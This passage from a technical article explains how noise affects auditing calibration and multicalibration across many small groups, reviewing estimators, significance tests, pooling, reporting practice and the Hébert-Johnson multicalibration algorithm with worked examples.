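Bootstrapping, a common way to estimate uncertainty, does not solve the problem. It draws many new samples from the observed data and records how much a result varies between them. Lum and colleagues tried it on 100 groups with identical true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. Across 1,000 trials, the standard 95% intervals never included zero. They were centred on a value that noise had already inflated, and resampling added more noise. Correcting for both sources of noise produced intervals that included zero more than 99% of the time.

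They also tested an income classifier on the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Their test set had eight age groups, the largest with 27% of the people and the smallest with 0.1%, or about 15 people. Without a correction, the analysis found clear differences in the true positive rate by age and by race. With the correction, the intervals for those differences included zero, so the data no longer showed that the classifier treated the groups differently, though they did not prove that it treated them equally.

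### Measured error for the exact true probabilities

On real data, $p^*$ is unknown, so nobody can be sure that a measured error is pure noise. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial cases from known rules. One set consists of memos about papers under peer review, and another of memos about companies that may default on their debts. Each memo reveals only part of what determines the outcome, but the exact probability given the visible information can be calculated, so $p^*$ itself can be audited.

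They measured multicalibration error over 53 groups in the peer-review cases and 45 in the credit cases, plus the whole population in each. Some groups were defined by relevant attributes, such as a company's sector combined with the state of the economy, and others by irrelevant ones, such as the number of pages in the company's report. They divided the scores in each group into ten bins, weighted the calibration gap in each combination of group and bin by its share of the population, and reported the largest weighted gap.

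The true error of $p^*$ is zero on this measure, but its measured error was positive at every sample size Dai and colleagues tried, in both sets of cases. They attribute this to the absolute values and the maximum, which turn random variation in either direction into a positive number. The measured errors approached the true ones as the samples grew.

Population weighting reduces the influence of small groups, so this noise need not have come from them. In a sample of 1,000 people, one combination of group and bin might contain 200 people and another 10. If $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 in both, the standard deviation of the per-member gap is 0.028 for the larger combination and 0.126 for the smaller. After weighting by population share, these become 0.0057 and 0.0013, so the larger combination is now noisier. Weighting therefore reduces the noise, and larger groups contribute more of what remains.

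The measure was still useful despite the noise. Dai and colleagues compared $p^*$ with a logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples and with a predictor that gives everyone the base rate. The base-rate predictor did substantially worse than the regression, so an auditor could rank those two correctly from their measured errors, even though a positive value alone would not show that either was miscalibrated.

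### How noise hides real miscalibration

The same noise that makes good predictors look bad can also conceal a predictor's faults. Suppose a group's outcome rate is truly 0.05 above its average score, and an auditor wants to detect this. A common test flags a group if the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which gives a 5% chance of flagging a group whose scores are right. To have an 80% chance of flagging a group with a real gap, that gap must be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in total. The number of people needed to detect a gap of $d$ is therefore

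$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2\;p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

When $p(1-p)$ is 0.16, detecting a gap $d$ of 0.05 takes about 500 people. A gap of 0.10 takes about 125 and a gap of 0.02 about 3,100, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

An auditor who tests 1,000 perfectly calibrated groups this way, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 50. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of groups, which raises the threshold for flagging each one. To detect a gap of 0.05 with 80% probability, the auditor then needs about 850 people per group for 10 groups, 1,200 for 100 groups and 1,540 for 1,000 groups. The number of groups again has only a modest effect, but the chance of detecting such a gap falls quickly as groups get smaller.

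| Groups | People per group | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection, testing one group | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.05, testing one group | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.05, testing all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.011 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.035 | 98% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.112 | 24% | 0.3% |

If all 1,000 groups in the last row had scores that were 0.05 too low, the auditor could expect to flag only two or three of them. Pooling the groups would reveal the problem because all the gaps have the same sign, but would hide it if half the groups had scores that were too high and half had scores that were too low. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in any given group, the auditor would need about 1.5 million people in total instead of 100,000. These figures apply to checking a finished predictor, not to learning a multicalibrated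 one.

Groups that get flagged usually look worse than they are. In a group of 100 tested alone, the measured gap must exceed 0.078 to be flagged, so a true gap of 0.05 is overstated by more than half whenever it is detected. When the auditor tests all 1,000 groups, the threshold rises to 0.162, more than three times the true gap.

Miscalibration that varies with the score is harder to detect than a constant gap. If a group's scores are wrong by 0.05 in only one of ten equally filled bins, the auditor needs 500 people in that bin to detect the error, and so 5,000 in the group. Testing all the bins together also reduces power. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that, for a small miscalibration of fixed size, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of people divided by the square root of the number of bins. Going from 10 bins to 40 therefore doubles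 the number of people needed, unless the finer bins expose gaps that the wider ones averaged away.

Roelofs and colleagues simulated how many samples a full calibration test needs. They used evenly spread scores and outcome rates that curved away from those scores, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500 samples, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. These limits applied to both the ordinary binned error and the researchers' improved measure.

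Without some assumption about how the gaps vary with the score, no sample size is enough to estimate the average squared gap accurately. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapt a theorem that shows this. If a predictor's scores cover some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and any sample size, there are populations in which the estimator is wrong on average by about 0.125 or more, a very large error for a squared gap. In practice, the gaps of most predictors vary fairly smoothly with the score, and Chatterjee and Barber show that this makes estimation possible.

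In a very small group, even the most extreme result may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes this point about differences in how often a model gives each group a negative decision, and it applies to calibration too. Suppose a lender gives every member of a small group a score of 0.8, and all of them repay. If the scores were right, this would happen with probability 0.055 in a group of 13 and 0.044 in a group of 14. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 14 people to reject the scores, even when everyone repays. If an auditor divides the 5% equally among 1,000 groups, the minimum rises to 45 people.

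*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measured how detection improves with subgroup size by planting a gap of 0.15 in a subgroup. Its method certified the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The single-group test described above would detect the gap at similar rates, 13% and 98%.

Many subgroups in real audits are too small by this standard. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared how well two types of clinical model distinguished between patients with different outcomes, which is a separate question from calibration. Of 156 subgroups, only 57 were large enough for an adequate test. The largest estimated difference was in a subgroup whose result was very uncertain.

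A small group that passes a calibration test may have well-calibrated scores, or it may have too few members for the test to detect miscalibration. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such a group as unresolved. Auditors can collect more outcomes or combine the group with similar ones. If they suspect harm but cannot get enough data, they can examine the decision procedure, the features it uses and the organisation's documented practice.

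## How should calibration be measured across many small groups?

An auditor with hundreds of small groups can estimate each group's error more carefully, scale it by its expected noise, or test it for significance. The auditor can also exclude or combine the smallest groups. All of these methods reduce false alarms, but they can also make a severe error in a small group harder to see. Researchers disagree about how much risk of missing such errors is acceptable.

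### Estimating one group's error

Bins are one source of noise, since splitting a group of 100 into ten bins leaves an average of only ten people in each. Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran published in 2024, uses a moving window instead. At each score, it combines the differences between outcomes and scores for people with similar scores, giving the most weight to the closest. It sets the window's width equal to the resulting error, so small groups with noisy results get wide windows.

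Under the normal approximation used earlier, a perfectly calibrated group of 100 with evenly spread scores has an average smooth ECE of roughly 0.065, compared with 0.101 for ECE with ten bins. That is still a lot of noise, and a wide smoothing window can average out gaps of opposite sign. Smooth ECE also estimates a smoothed quantity rather than the ECE itself, as *V-ECE* points out.

The V-ECE estimator removes the upward bias in a different way. It splits the group's members into five parts and fits a recalibration curve, which estimates the outcome rate at each score, to four of them. For each person in the fifth part, let $s_i$ be +1 if the curve is above that person's score, −1 if it is below, and 0 if they are equal. After each part has had its turn, the estimate is

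$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,\bigl(y_i - p(x_i)\bigr).$$

A person's own outcome does not affect their sign $s_i$, so the noise in that outcome averages to zero instead of always adding to the error. If every sign is right, the expected value of the estimate is the true ECE. Each wrong sign lowers the expected value, so the estimate tends to be too low. V-ECE replaces negative results with zero.

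In a small group, the curve often gets the sign of the gap wrong. Suppose a group of 100 people has a true gap of +0.05 at every score. A curve that shifts all scores by the same amount, fitted to 80 of them, gets the sign right about 87% of the time. The expected estimate, before negative estimates are set to zero, is 0.05 × (0.87 − 0.13), or 0.037. A curve fitted separately in ten bins of eight people gets the sign right only 64% of the time, which lowers the expected estimate to 0.014. The ordinary binned ECE would average 0.109 for the same group.

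*V-ECE* tests estimators of calibration error on 176 yes-or-no classifiers trained on real data. It draws new outcomes from a known calibration curve, so the true error is known. Most estimators that fit a curve to the evaluation data overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for variants of V-ECE. The default V-ECE was significantly more accurate than smooth ECE, but not significantly different in accuracy from ordinary ECE with equally filled bins. Estimators fitted to the evaluation data were better than V-ECE at ranking models by their ECE. The smallest test set had 915 cases, so these results may not hold for groups of a few dozen.

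Squaring the gaps allows an auditor to subtract the noise correctly, because the expected square of a measured gap is the true gap squared plus the variance of the noise. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, use an estimator that does this. For one score per person, with $u_i = y_i - p(x_i)$ and $n_b$ people in bin $b$, it is

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{n_b-1}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in b\\ i\neq j}} u_i u_j .$$

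Multiplying only the errors of different people leaves out each person's own squared error, which is always positive and causes the bias.

Sun and colleagues then construct a confidence interval around $T$. The usual method fails because $T$ varies on a different scale for calibrated models than for miscalibrated ones, and because a squared error cannot be negative. Their interval includes zero whenever $T$ is small enough to be consistent with perfect calibration. They also find that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when that error is small.

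Their guarantee applies only when every bin has many people. If a group of 100 has a true gap of 0.05 in each of ten bins, the squared error is 0.0025. $T$ is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.0085, more than three times the squared error. In a group of 10,000 with the same gap, the standard deviation is 0.0004. A confidence interval shows how uncertain a small group's result is but doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

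### Dividing each group's error by its noise

Guy and colleagues avoid bins and scale each group's error by its expected noise. Sort the $n_k$ members of group $k$ by score, write $p_i$ for the score of the $i$-th member, and keep a running total of the differences between outcomes and scores:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{j}(y_i - p_i), \qquad C_0 = 0.$$

The group's error is the Kuiper statistic,

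$$D_k = \max_{0\le j\le n_k} C_j \;-\; \min_{0\le j\le n_k} C_j,$$

which equals the largest absolute total gap over any range of scores. If the true outcome rate is above the score throughout, the total tends to climb steadily and $D_k$ is close to the ECE. If the gaps alternate in sign along the range of scores, they partly cancel, so a group's true Kuiper value is never larger than its true ECE.

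When every score is right, the running total is a random walk, and its endpoint has standard deviation

$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

The expected value of $D_k$ is then at most about $1.6\,\sigma_k$. Writing $k = 0$ for the whole population, the metric for multicalibration is

$$M = \max_{k}\; D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k}.$$

If scores have a similar distribution in every group, $\sigma_0/\sigma_k$ is the square root of the group's share of the population. $M$ therefore gives small groups less weight than the per-member error does, but more than the population-weighted error does. In the earlier example, population weighting ranked a 50% group that was off by one percentage point as worse than a 1% group that was off by 30. If each group's gaps all have the same sign, the scaling in $M$ reverses this ranking, giving 0.030 for the small group and 0.007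 for the large one.

Guy and colleagues tested the effect of this scaling on their model of which Californian households had a tablet computer. They generated up to 1,000 subgroups, each with at least 10 households, by repeatedly splitting the population at the median of a randomly chosen attribute. They then compared results before and after isotonic regression, which recalibrates scores with a curve that never decreases. All figures come from the quarter of the data held out from training.

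| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper statistic, whole population | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| $M$, with the noise adjustment | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Largest Kuiper statistic in any subgroup, unadjusted | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Expected from noise alone in that subgroup | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The rise in the unadjusted maximum from 0.41 to 0.53 is weak evidence that recalibration made the model worse. The last row implies that the worst subgroups were tiny, equivalent to at most 18 equally weighted households. The expected noise in one such subgroup is 0.2, but it is larger in the worst of many. Among 1,000 separate subgroups that small, the largest value would often be around 0.4 even if every score were right.

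Guy and colleagues consider the unadjusted maximum calibration error across groups useless. They compared 72 combinations of model, recalibration method and prediction task, and this maximum was large in all of them but seldom more than a few times its expected noise.

The adjusted metric has a different weakness. Before recalibration, $M$ exactly equaled the error for the whole population, so it gave no separate information about subgroups. Guy and colleagues think the overall error should come first, since users generally fix gross problems before looking for subtler ones. In a smaller test on Orange County, the worst subgroup before recalibration came from splits on household income and a survey weight. After recalibration, the worst subgroup was several splits further down and involved language and the householders' sexes.

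### Testing each group

A significance test gives a decision about each group instead of ranking the groups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that the choice of test is partly a moral question. They calculate that a European audit could easily have to cover 2,592 groups, one for each combination of three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

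They set three requirements for a fairness measure. "Minimal justice" means the standard must not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. "Consistent conceptualization" means the measure must apply one idea of fairness to everyone, without exceptions for small numbers of people. "Incentive compatibility" means it must not reward developers for collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong.

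Weighting errors by population share violates minimal justice because it allows a group one tenth the size to have ten times the error. It can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted difference is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer gathers more data on the group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted difference rises to 0.14, even if the model is no less accurate for anyone.

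Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests as illustrations, using accuracy instead of calibration. Let $m(G)$ be the measured accuracy in group $G$ and $n_G$ the number of people in it. Each test finds the highest accuracy $c$ that satisfies its condition for every group:

$$\text{optimist: } c \le m(G) + 1.64\sqrt{\tfrac{m(G)(1-m(G))}{n_G}}, \qquad \text{pessimist: } c \le m(G) - 1.64\sqrt{\tfrac{m(G)(1-m(G))}{n_G}}.$$

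The optimist presumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist presumes that it is unfair until the data show otherwise. If the worst group has 25 members and the model is right for 60% of them, the optimist accepts the model as fair when the required accuracy is at most 0.76, and the pessimist only when it is at most 0.44. If the group has 400 members and the model is still right for 60% of them, these limits are 0.64 and 0.56. The extra data lower the optimist's limit, so a developer who wants a high limit under the optimist's presumption has a reason not to collect more data.

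Himmelreich and colleagues used 18 standard fairness datasets to see whether this happens in practice. They trained models on increasing amounts of data from the group that determined each result. The optimist's figure and accuracy both tended to rise, so the test did not discourage data collection in these datasets. Some curves were erratic because the group had only one or two members.

The pessimist's approach to calibration would require many people in each group. Suppose the auditor must rule out a gap of more than 0.05 between a group's average score and its outcome rate, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.16. A group then needs about 170 people to pass even if its measured gap is exactly zero. It needs about 550 to have an 80% chance of passing if its true gap is zero.

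*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes different tests for large and small groups to check whether a group receives favourable decisions as often as everyone else. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions both inside and outside the group, the auditor uses a normal approximation. Otherwise, the auditor starts by assuming that all rates are equally plausible, then simulates many pairs of rates consistent with the observed decisions. The auditor flags the group if the middle 95% of the simulated differences between the two rates excludes zero.

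The researchers compared the adaptive test with a fixed threshold that flags any difference above 0.1. They randomly split data on criminal defendants into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, the fixed threshold gave a warning in about half the splits, while the adaptive test gave none. In a large group from the Adult income data, the adaptive test detected a difference that the threshold missed. The adaptive test cannot detect a disadvantage in very small groups. If 90% of the population receives an unfavourable decision, for example, a group must have at least 35 members for the test to show a disadvantage.

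*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* applies significance testing to training. It defines the "significant excess" of a group's disparity as the distance from zero to the nearer end of its confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. A disparity of 0.15 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25 has a significant excess of 0.05. The method mainly penalises disparities larger than noise could explain.

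Among methods that at least halved the average significant excess, this one gave the most accurate probabilities on all five datasets. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its training penalty approximates that excess. The result is clearer on German credit data with about 16 training examples per group, where almost no disparity was significant. Under a strong fairness penalty, the model's log loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed at about 0.53. When the researchers removed the significance threshold, the loss rose to 0.69, about the same as giving everyone a probability of 50%. They acknowledge that a real disparity in a small group may not reach significance, and the method then does little to correct it.

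Neither method has yet been tried on calibration. The same logic would apply, but an auditor would have to test for gaps at different scores, which would leave even fewer people for each comparison.

### Minimum sizes and pooling

The simplest remedy is to exclude small groups. Guy and colleagues suggest requiring at least 10 members, but at that size the difference between a group's average score and its outcome rate has a standard deviation of about 0.13 when $p(1-p)$ is 0.16. With 100 members, it is 0.04. The minimum should be a number of people rather than a share of the sample, because noise depends on the count. A group with 1% of the population has 10,000 members in a sample of a million but only 10 in a sample of 1,000.

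A minimum group size that controls the noise can exclude most of the groups in an audit. If 100,000 people were spread evenly over 2,592 groups, each group would have about 39 members, and a minimum of 100 would exclude every group.

Hierarchical models keep small groups in the audit by pooling information between related ones. Suppose a group's measured gap $g_k$ is its true gap plus noise with standard deviation $s_k$, and the true gaps of related groups vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the group's true gap is

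$$\hat d_k = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_k^2}\,(g_k - \mu).$$

An auditor can estimate $\tau^2$ with the formula from Lum and colleagues, which subtracts the average squared noise from the measured variance across groups. If every group is well calibrated, $\tau^2$ will be close to zero and all the estimates will move towards the common mean, which eliminates most false alarms.

Suppose $\mu$ is 0 and $\tau$ is 0.03. The estimate is then 98% of the measured gap for a group of 10,000, 85% for a group of 1,000 and 36% for a group of 100. For the group of 100, the typical error of the estimate falls from 0.040 to 0.024. But if one such group has a true gap of 0.30, unlike that of any related group, its average estimate is only 0.11. The model's 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.16 and miss the true value.

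Pooling by attribute can hide errors specific to a combination of attributes. In the earlier example, scores were calibrated by group and by age but off by 0.1 in every combination of the two. A model that adds a group effect to an age effect predicts no gap in that case. An extra term for each combination would reveal the gaps if there were plenty of data, but with small samples the model would shrink that term towards zero.

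Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models may estimate fairness more accurately than raw figures, but argue that these models do not allow the same statistical and ethical analysis as confidence intervals. The small-group test in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* is also Bayesian. It does not pool groups by default, although an auditor can add prior information.

### Severe errors and strong evidence

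Guy and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling suppresses large errors in small groups that would otherwise determine the maximum. They argue that without it the metric mostly measures noise, and that smaller groups gain influence as calibration in the larger ones improves. The objection that population weighting leaves small groups unprotected also applies to $M$, though less strongly because $M$ uses the square root of each group's share of the population.

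This example compares three groups in a population of 100,000. For simplicity, it uses the gap between average score and outcome rate instead of the Kuiper statistic, and sets $p(1-p)$ to 0.16.

| Group | People | Measured gap | Population-weighted | Scaled as in $M$ | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| B | 100 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.0063 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
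| C | 20 | 0.20 | 0.00004 | 0.0028 | 0.02 to 0.38 |

Group A ranks first under both kinds of scaling, although its scores are off by only one percentage point. Group B's error is 20 times as large, and the evidence for it is almost as strong, with a gap 5.0 standard deviations from zero compared with 5.6 for A. Dividing by noise ranks groups by the strength of the evidence that they are miscalibrated, so a large group can rank high because of a trivial error.

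The lower end of the interval, which is the significant excess, is a better basis for ranking. It is 0.12 for B and 0.006 for A, so B comes first. If the auditor examined 1,000 groups and widened the intervals to allow for that, B's interval would still exclude zero and C's would not, so the auditor can avoid false alarms without hiding B's error. Avoiding false alarms conflicts with catching severe errors in groups like C, where the data cannot distinguish a severe error from bad luck. Whether the model passes then depends on whether the auditor gives it the benefit of the doubt.

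### What can be audited at all

An auditor might also want to know how much a model's scores would have to change to become multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, define this distance as the average change in score needed to reach the nearest perfectly multicalibrated predictor. They prove that in some cases no finite sample is enough to estimate it, even with two large groups.

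In one example, a population has three equally common kinds of people. The first group contains kinds 1 and 2, and the second contains kinds 2 and 3. The true probabilities for the three kinds are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and the predictor gives everyone a score of 0.5. Both groups have an outcome rate of 0.5, so the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance from multicalibration is zero.

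Now suppose the true probability for kind 3 is 0.801. The outcome rate in the second group becomes 0.5005, so giving everyone 0.5 is too low by 0.0005 there. Raising the second group's scores to 0.5005 would break calibration in the first group, because kind 2 belongs to both. The only perfectly multicalibrated predictor is now the one that gives the true probabilities, so the distance jumps from zero to about 0.30. For any sample size, a change in kind 3's probability could be too small to detect and still cause this jump.

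The largest population-weighted group error does not jump in this way, so an auditor can estimate it. But a small value does not mean that a small change to the scores would make the predictor multicalibrated. Derhake and colleagues add that the unweighted version is unlikely to be auditable, because very small groups can raise it unpredictably. A guarantee for every group, however small, would require data on groups that the sample might not contain.

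They also propose a distance that requires calibration on all intersections of the groups. In the example, this separates the three kinds of people, so the distance is about 0.30 whether kind 3's probability is 0.8 or 0.801. An auditor can estimate this distance when there are few groups, or when most people fall into a small number of intersections. But 20 groups can produce more than a million intersections. Derhake and colleagues construct a case in which the data needed to distinguish a distance of 0 from one of 0.5 grows faster than any fixed power of the number of groups.

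### What a report should state

For each group, a report should give the number of people, the measured error and a confidence interval. It should name the estimator, because binned ECE tends to be too high and V-ECE too low. It should also state whether the errors are per-member, population-weighted or scaled by noise, because a different group can rank first under each, even with the same data.

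The report should state how many groups the auditor examined, how the auditor chose them, and which were too small to assess. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* warns that auditors could hide bias by choosing the most favourable measure, and recommends reporting every measure tested.

An entry might read: "Women over 60 in the lowest income band: 140 people, gap between outcome rate and average score +0.09, 95% interval +0.02 to +0.16, one of 630 groups examined." The number of groups matters because adjusting for all 630 widens the interval to between −0.04 and +0.22. The scores for these women may be far too low or roughly right, and the auditor would need more outcomes to find out.

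## What does multicalibration require, and how is a predictor made to satisfy it?

An audit can show which groups have miscalibrated scores, but it does not correct the scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined multicalibration precisely and gave an algorithm that achieves it.

### The definition

The definition starts from a collection of groups and a grid that cuts the scores from 0 to 1 into ranges of width $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ there are ten ranges. Let a slice be the members of one group whose scores fall in one range, such as women who score between 0.3 and 0.4. A predictor $p$ is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ if, for every group $S$ in the collection and every score range $v$,

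$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p^*(x) - p(x) \mid x \in S,\ p(x) \in v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

except in slices that contain less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of the group.

This exception covers score ranges that contain few of the group's members. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1, a slice with less than 1% of the group's members can have any error. There are ten ranges, so the exempt slices together hold less than 10% of the group, which keeps the group's per-member error below 0.2.

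The guarantees also exclude small groups, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove them only for collections in which every group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 and the population is 100,000, the guarantees don't cover a group of 900 people. In a group of 1,000, they cover slices of ten people or more.

Above these minimums, the definition measures each gap relative to the slice's own size, not the whole population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose this because a predictor could otherwise use thousands of different scores, each for a handful of people, and no single error would be large enough to matter.

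### Which groups can the collection include?

The collection of groups can be very large, but a program of limited size must be able to decide from a person's record whether they belong to each group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call such groups computationally identifiable. Their examples include groups defined by a combination of four attributes and groups that a small decision tree can pick out. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million ways to choose four and fix their values. The groups need not be defined by sex, ethnicity or any other sensitive attribute.

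Without a limit of this kind, a predictor could satisfy the definition only if its scores were close to the true probabilities for most people. Suppose every conceivable set of people counted as a group. One such group would be everyone whose true probability exceeds their score by more than $\alpha$. Every slice of this group has a gap above $\alpha$, and the exempt slices are too small to contain the whole group, so the predictor fails unless the group makes up less than $\gamma$ of the population. The same argument applies to people whose scores are too high by more than $\alpha$. Calibration in every conceivable group would therefore put all but a fraction $2\gamma$ of the scores within $\alpha$ of $p^*$.

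Nobody could pick out either set without knowing $p^*$. Limiting the size of the programs that define groups excludes such sets unless the records reveal them. Allowing larger programs strengthens the guarantee, and at the extreme it covers every group that any efficient program could identify.

### The algorithm

The algorithm looks for a slice with a large gap, corrects it, and looks again.

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from the scores of an existing model.
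2. Go through every group and score range, skipping the exempt slices, and compare each slice's average score with an estimate of its outcome rate.
3. If the gap is too large, add the estimated gap to the score of everyone in the slice. Raise any resulting score below 0 to 0, and lower any above 1 to 1.
4. Repeat until a full pass finds nothing to correct.
5. Within each score range, give everyone in the population the average score of that range.

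The last step leaves at most one score per range. It changes each person's score by at most $\lambda$, so the final tolerance is $\alpha + \lambda$. A lender who wants a final tolerance of 0.1 could set $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to 0.05 each.

To score a new applicant, the lender repeats the corrections in order. For each correction, if the applicant belongs to a certain group and their current score lies in a certain range, the lender adds a stored number to the score.

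The second step is harder when the outcome rates are estimated from a sample. Each correction changes the scores, which changes who is in each slice, so the same data that help determine the next check are also used to perform it. Over many corrections, the algorithm could fit chance patterns in the sample.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduce this risk by having the algorithm submit the slice's average score as a guess. If the guess differs from the slice's true outcome rate by less than $\alpha/2$, the reply is only that the guess is close enough. If it differs by more than $\alpha$, the reply is an estimate of the outcome rate that is accurate to within $\alpha/4$. For differences in between, either reply is possible. The procedure that produces the replies also adds random noise, using methods from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing much about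 any one person. Because the replies reveal little about individual records, the algorithm has little opportunity to overfit those records.

### Why the algorithm stops

Correcting one slice can disturb the calibration of others, so it is not obvious that the corrections ever end. The proof that they do uses the mean squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities, $\mathbb{E}[(p^*(x) - p(x))^2]$, which every correction must lower even though nobody can compute it.

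Take a slice with population share $m$ and true gap $d$, which is the average of $p^* - p$ among its members. Adding $d$ to all their scores lowers the mean squared distance by

$$m\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p^*-p)^2 - (p^*-p-d)^2\bigr] = m\,\bigl(2d\,\mathbb{E}[p^*-p] - d^2\bigr) = m\,d^2,$$

where the expectations are over people in the slice. Moving a score that has left the interval from 0 to 1 back to its nearer end lowers the distance further, because $p^*$ always lies inside the interval.

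If the estimate of the gap is off by $e$, the reduction is $m(d^2 - e^2)$. The algorithm makes a correction only when $|d|$ is at least $\alpha/2$, and $|e|$ is at most $\alpha/4$, so the reduction is at least $\tfrac{3}{16}m\alpha^2$. The slice contains at least a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of a group whose share is at least $\gamma$, which means that $m$ is at least $\alpha\lambda\gamma$. Every correction therefore lowers the distance by at least

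$$\tfrac{3}{16}\,\alpha^3\lambda\gamma.$$

When every score starts at 0.5, the mean squared distance is at most 1/4, and it cannot fall below zero. The number of corrections is therefore at most $\tfrac{4}{3}/(\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$. With $\lambda = \alpha$, the bound is of order $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$.

The bound on the number of corrections does not depend on the number of groups, although a larger collection takes longer to search. The bound is high, about 1.3 million when $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, because it covers the worst case, in which every correction applies to the smallest permitted slice and removes the smallest permitted gap.

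### A run on the four-cell population

In the four-cell population from earlier, everyone has a score of 0.3, and the true rates are 0.1 for A-young, 0.3 for A-old, 0.2 for B-young and 0.6 for B-old. Suppose the collection contains only the groups A, B, young and old. Suppose also that the tolerance is small, the estimates are exact, and the score grid is fine enough that the scores below stay distinct.

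| Slice corrected | Gap | A-young | A-old | B-young | B-old | Mean squared distance to $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0350 |
| A, score 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| B, score 0.3 | +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0250 |
| Young, score 0.2 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0225 |
| Young, score 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0125 |
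| Old, score 0.2 | +0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0100 |
| Old, score 0.4 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

The algorithm reaches the true rates after six corrections, although none of the four cells is a group in the collection. The first two corrections give members of A and B different scores, so the young people who score 0.2 are exactly the A-young cell. The algorithm can then detect a gap that had averaged out among all young people.

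For these true rates, no other predictor is perfectly calibrated in all four groups, but in some populations another predictor can be. In the earlier example, scores were calibrated by group and by age but off by 0.1 in every cell, so the algorithm would stop immediately. The auditor would have to add at least one of the cells to the collection to correct that error.

### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement and easier to satisfy. The average score in each group must be within $\alpha$ of the average true probability there, whatever the individual scores are. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call such a predictor accurate in expectation. The algorithm for multiaccuracy shifts the scores of a whole group at a time, a procedure they credit to work in complexity theory by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan.

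| Group corrected | Shift | A-young | A-old | B-young | B-old | Mean squared distance to $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0350 |
| A | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| B | +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0250 |
| Young | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.0138 |
| Old | +0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |

All four groups now have the right average score, so the algorithm stops, even though every cell is still off by 0.05. Shifting whole groups can only add one amount for membership in A or B and another for age. The resulting scores are 0.30 higher for old people than for young people in both A and B, but the true difference is 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B.

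Multiaccuracy can also permit arbitrary differences between the scores of people with the same true probability. Suppose everyone in a group has a true probability of 0.5, and a predictor scores half of them 1 and the other half 0. The group's average score is right, but every individual score is off by 0.5.

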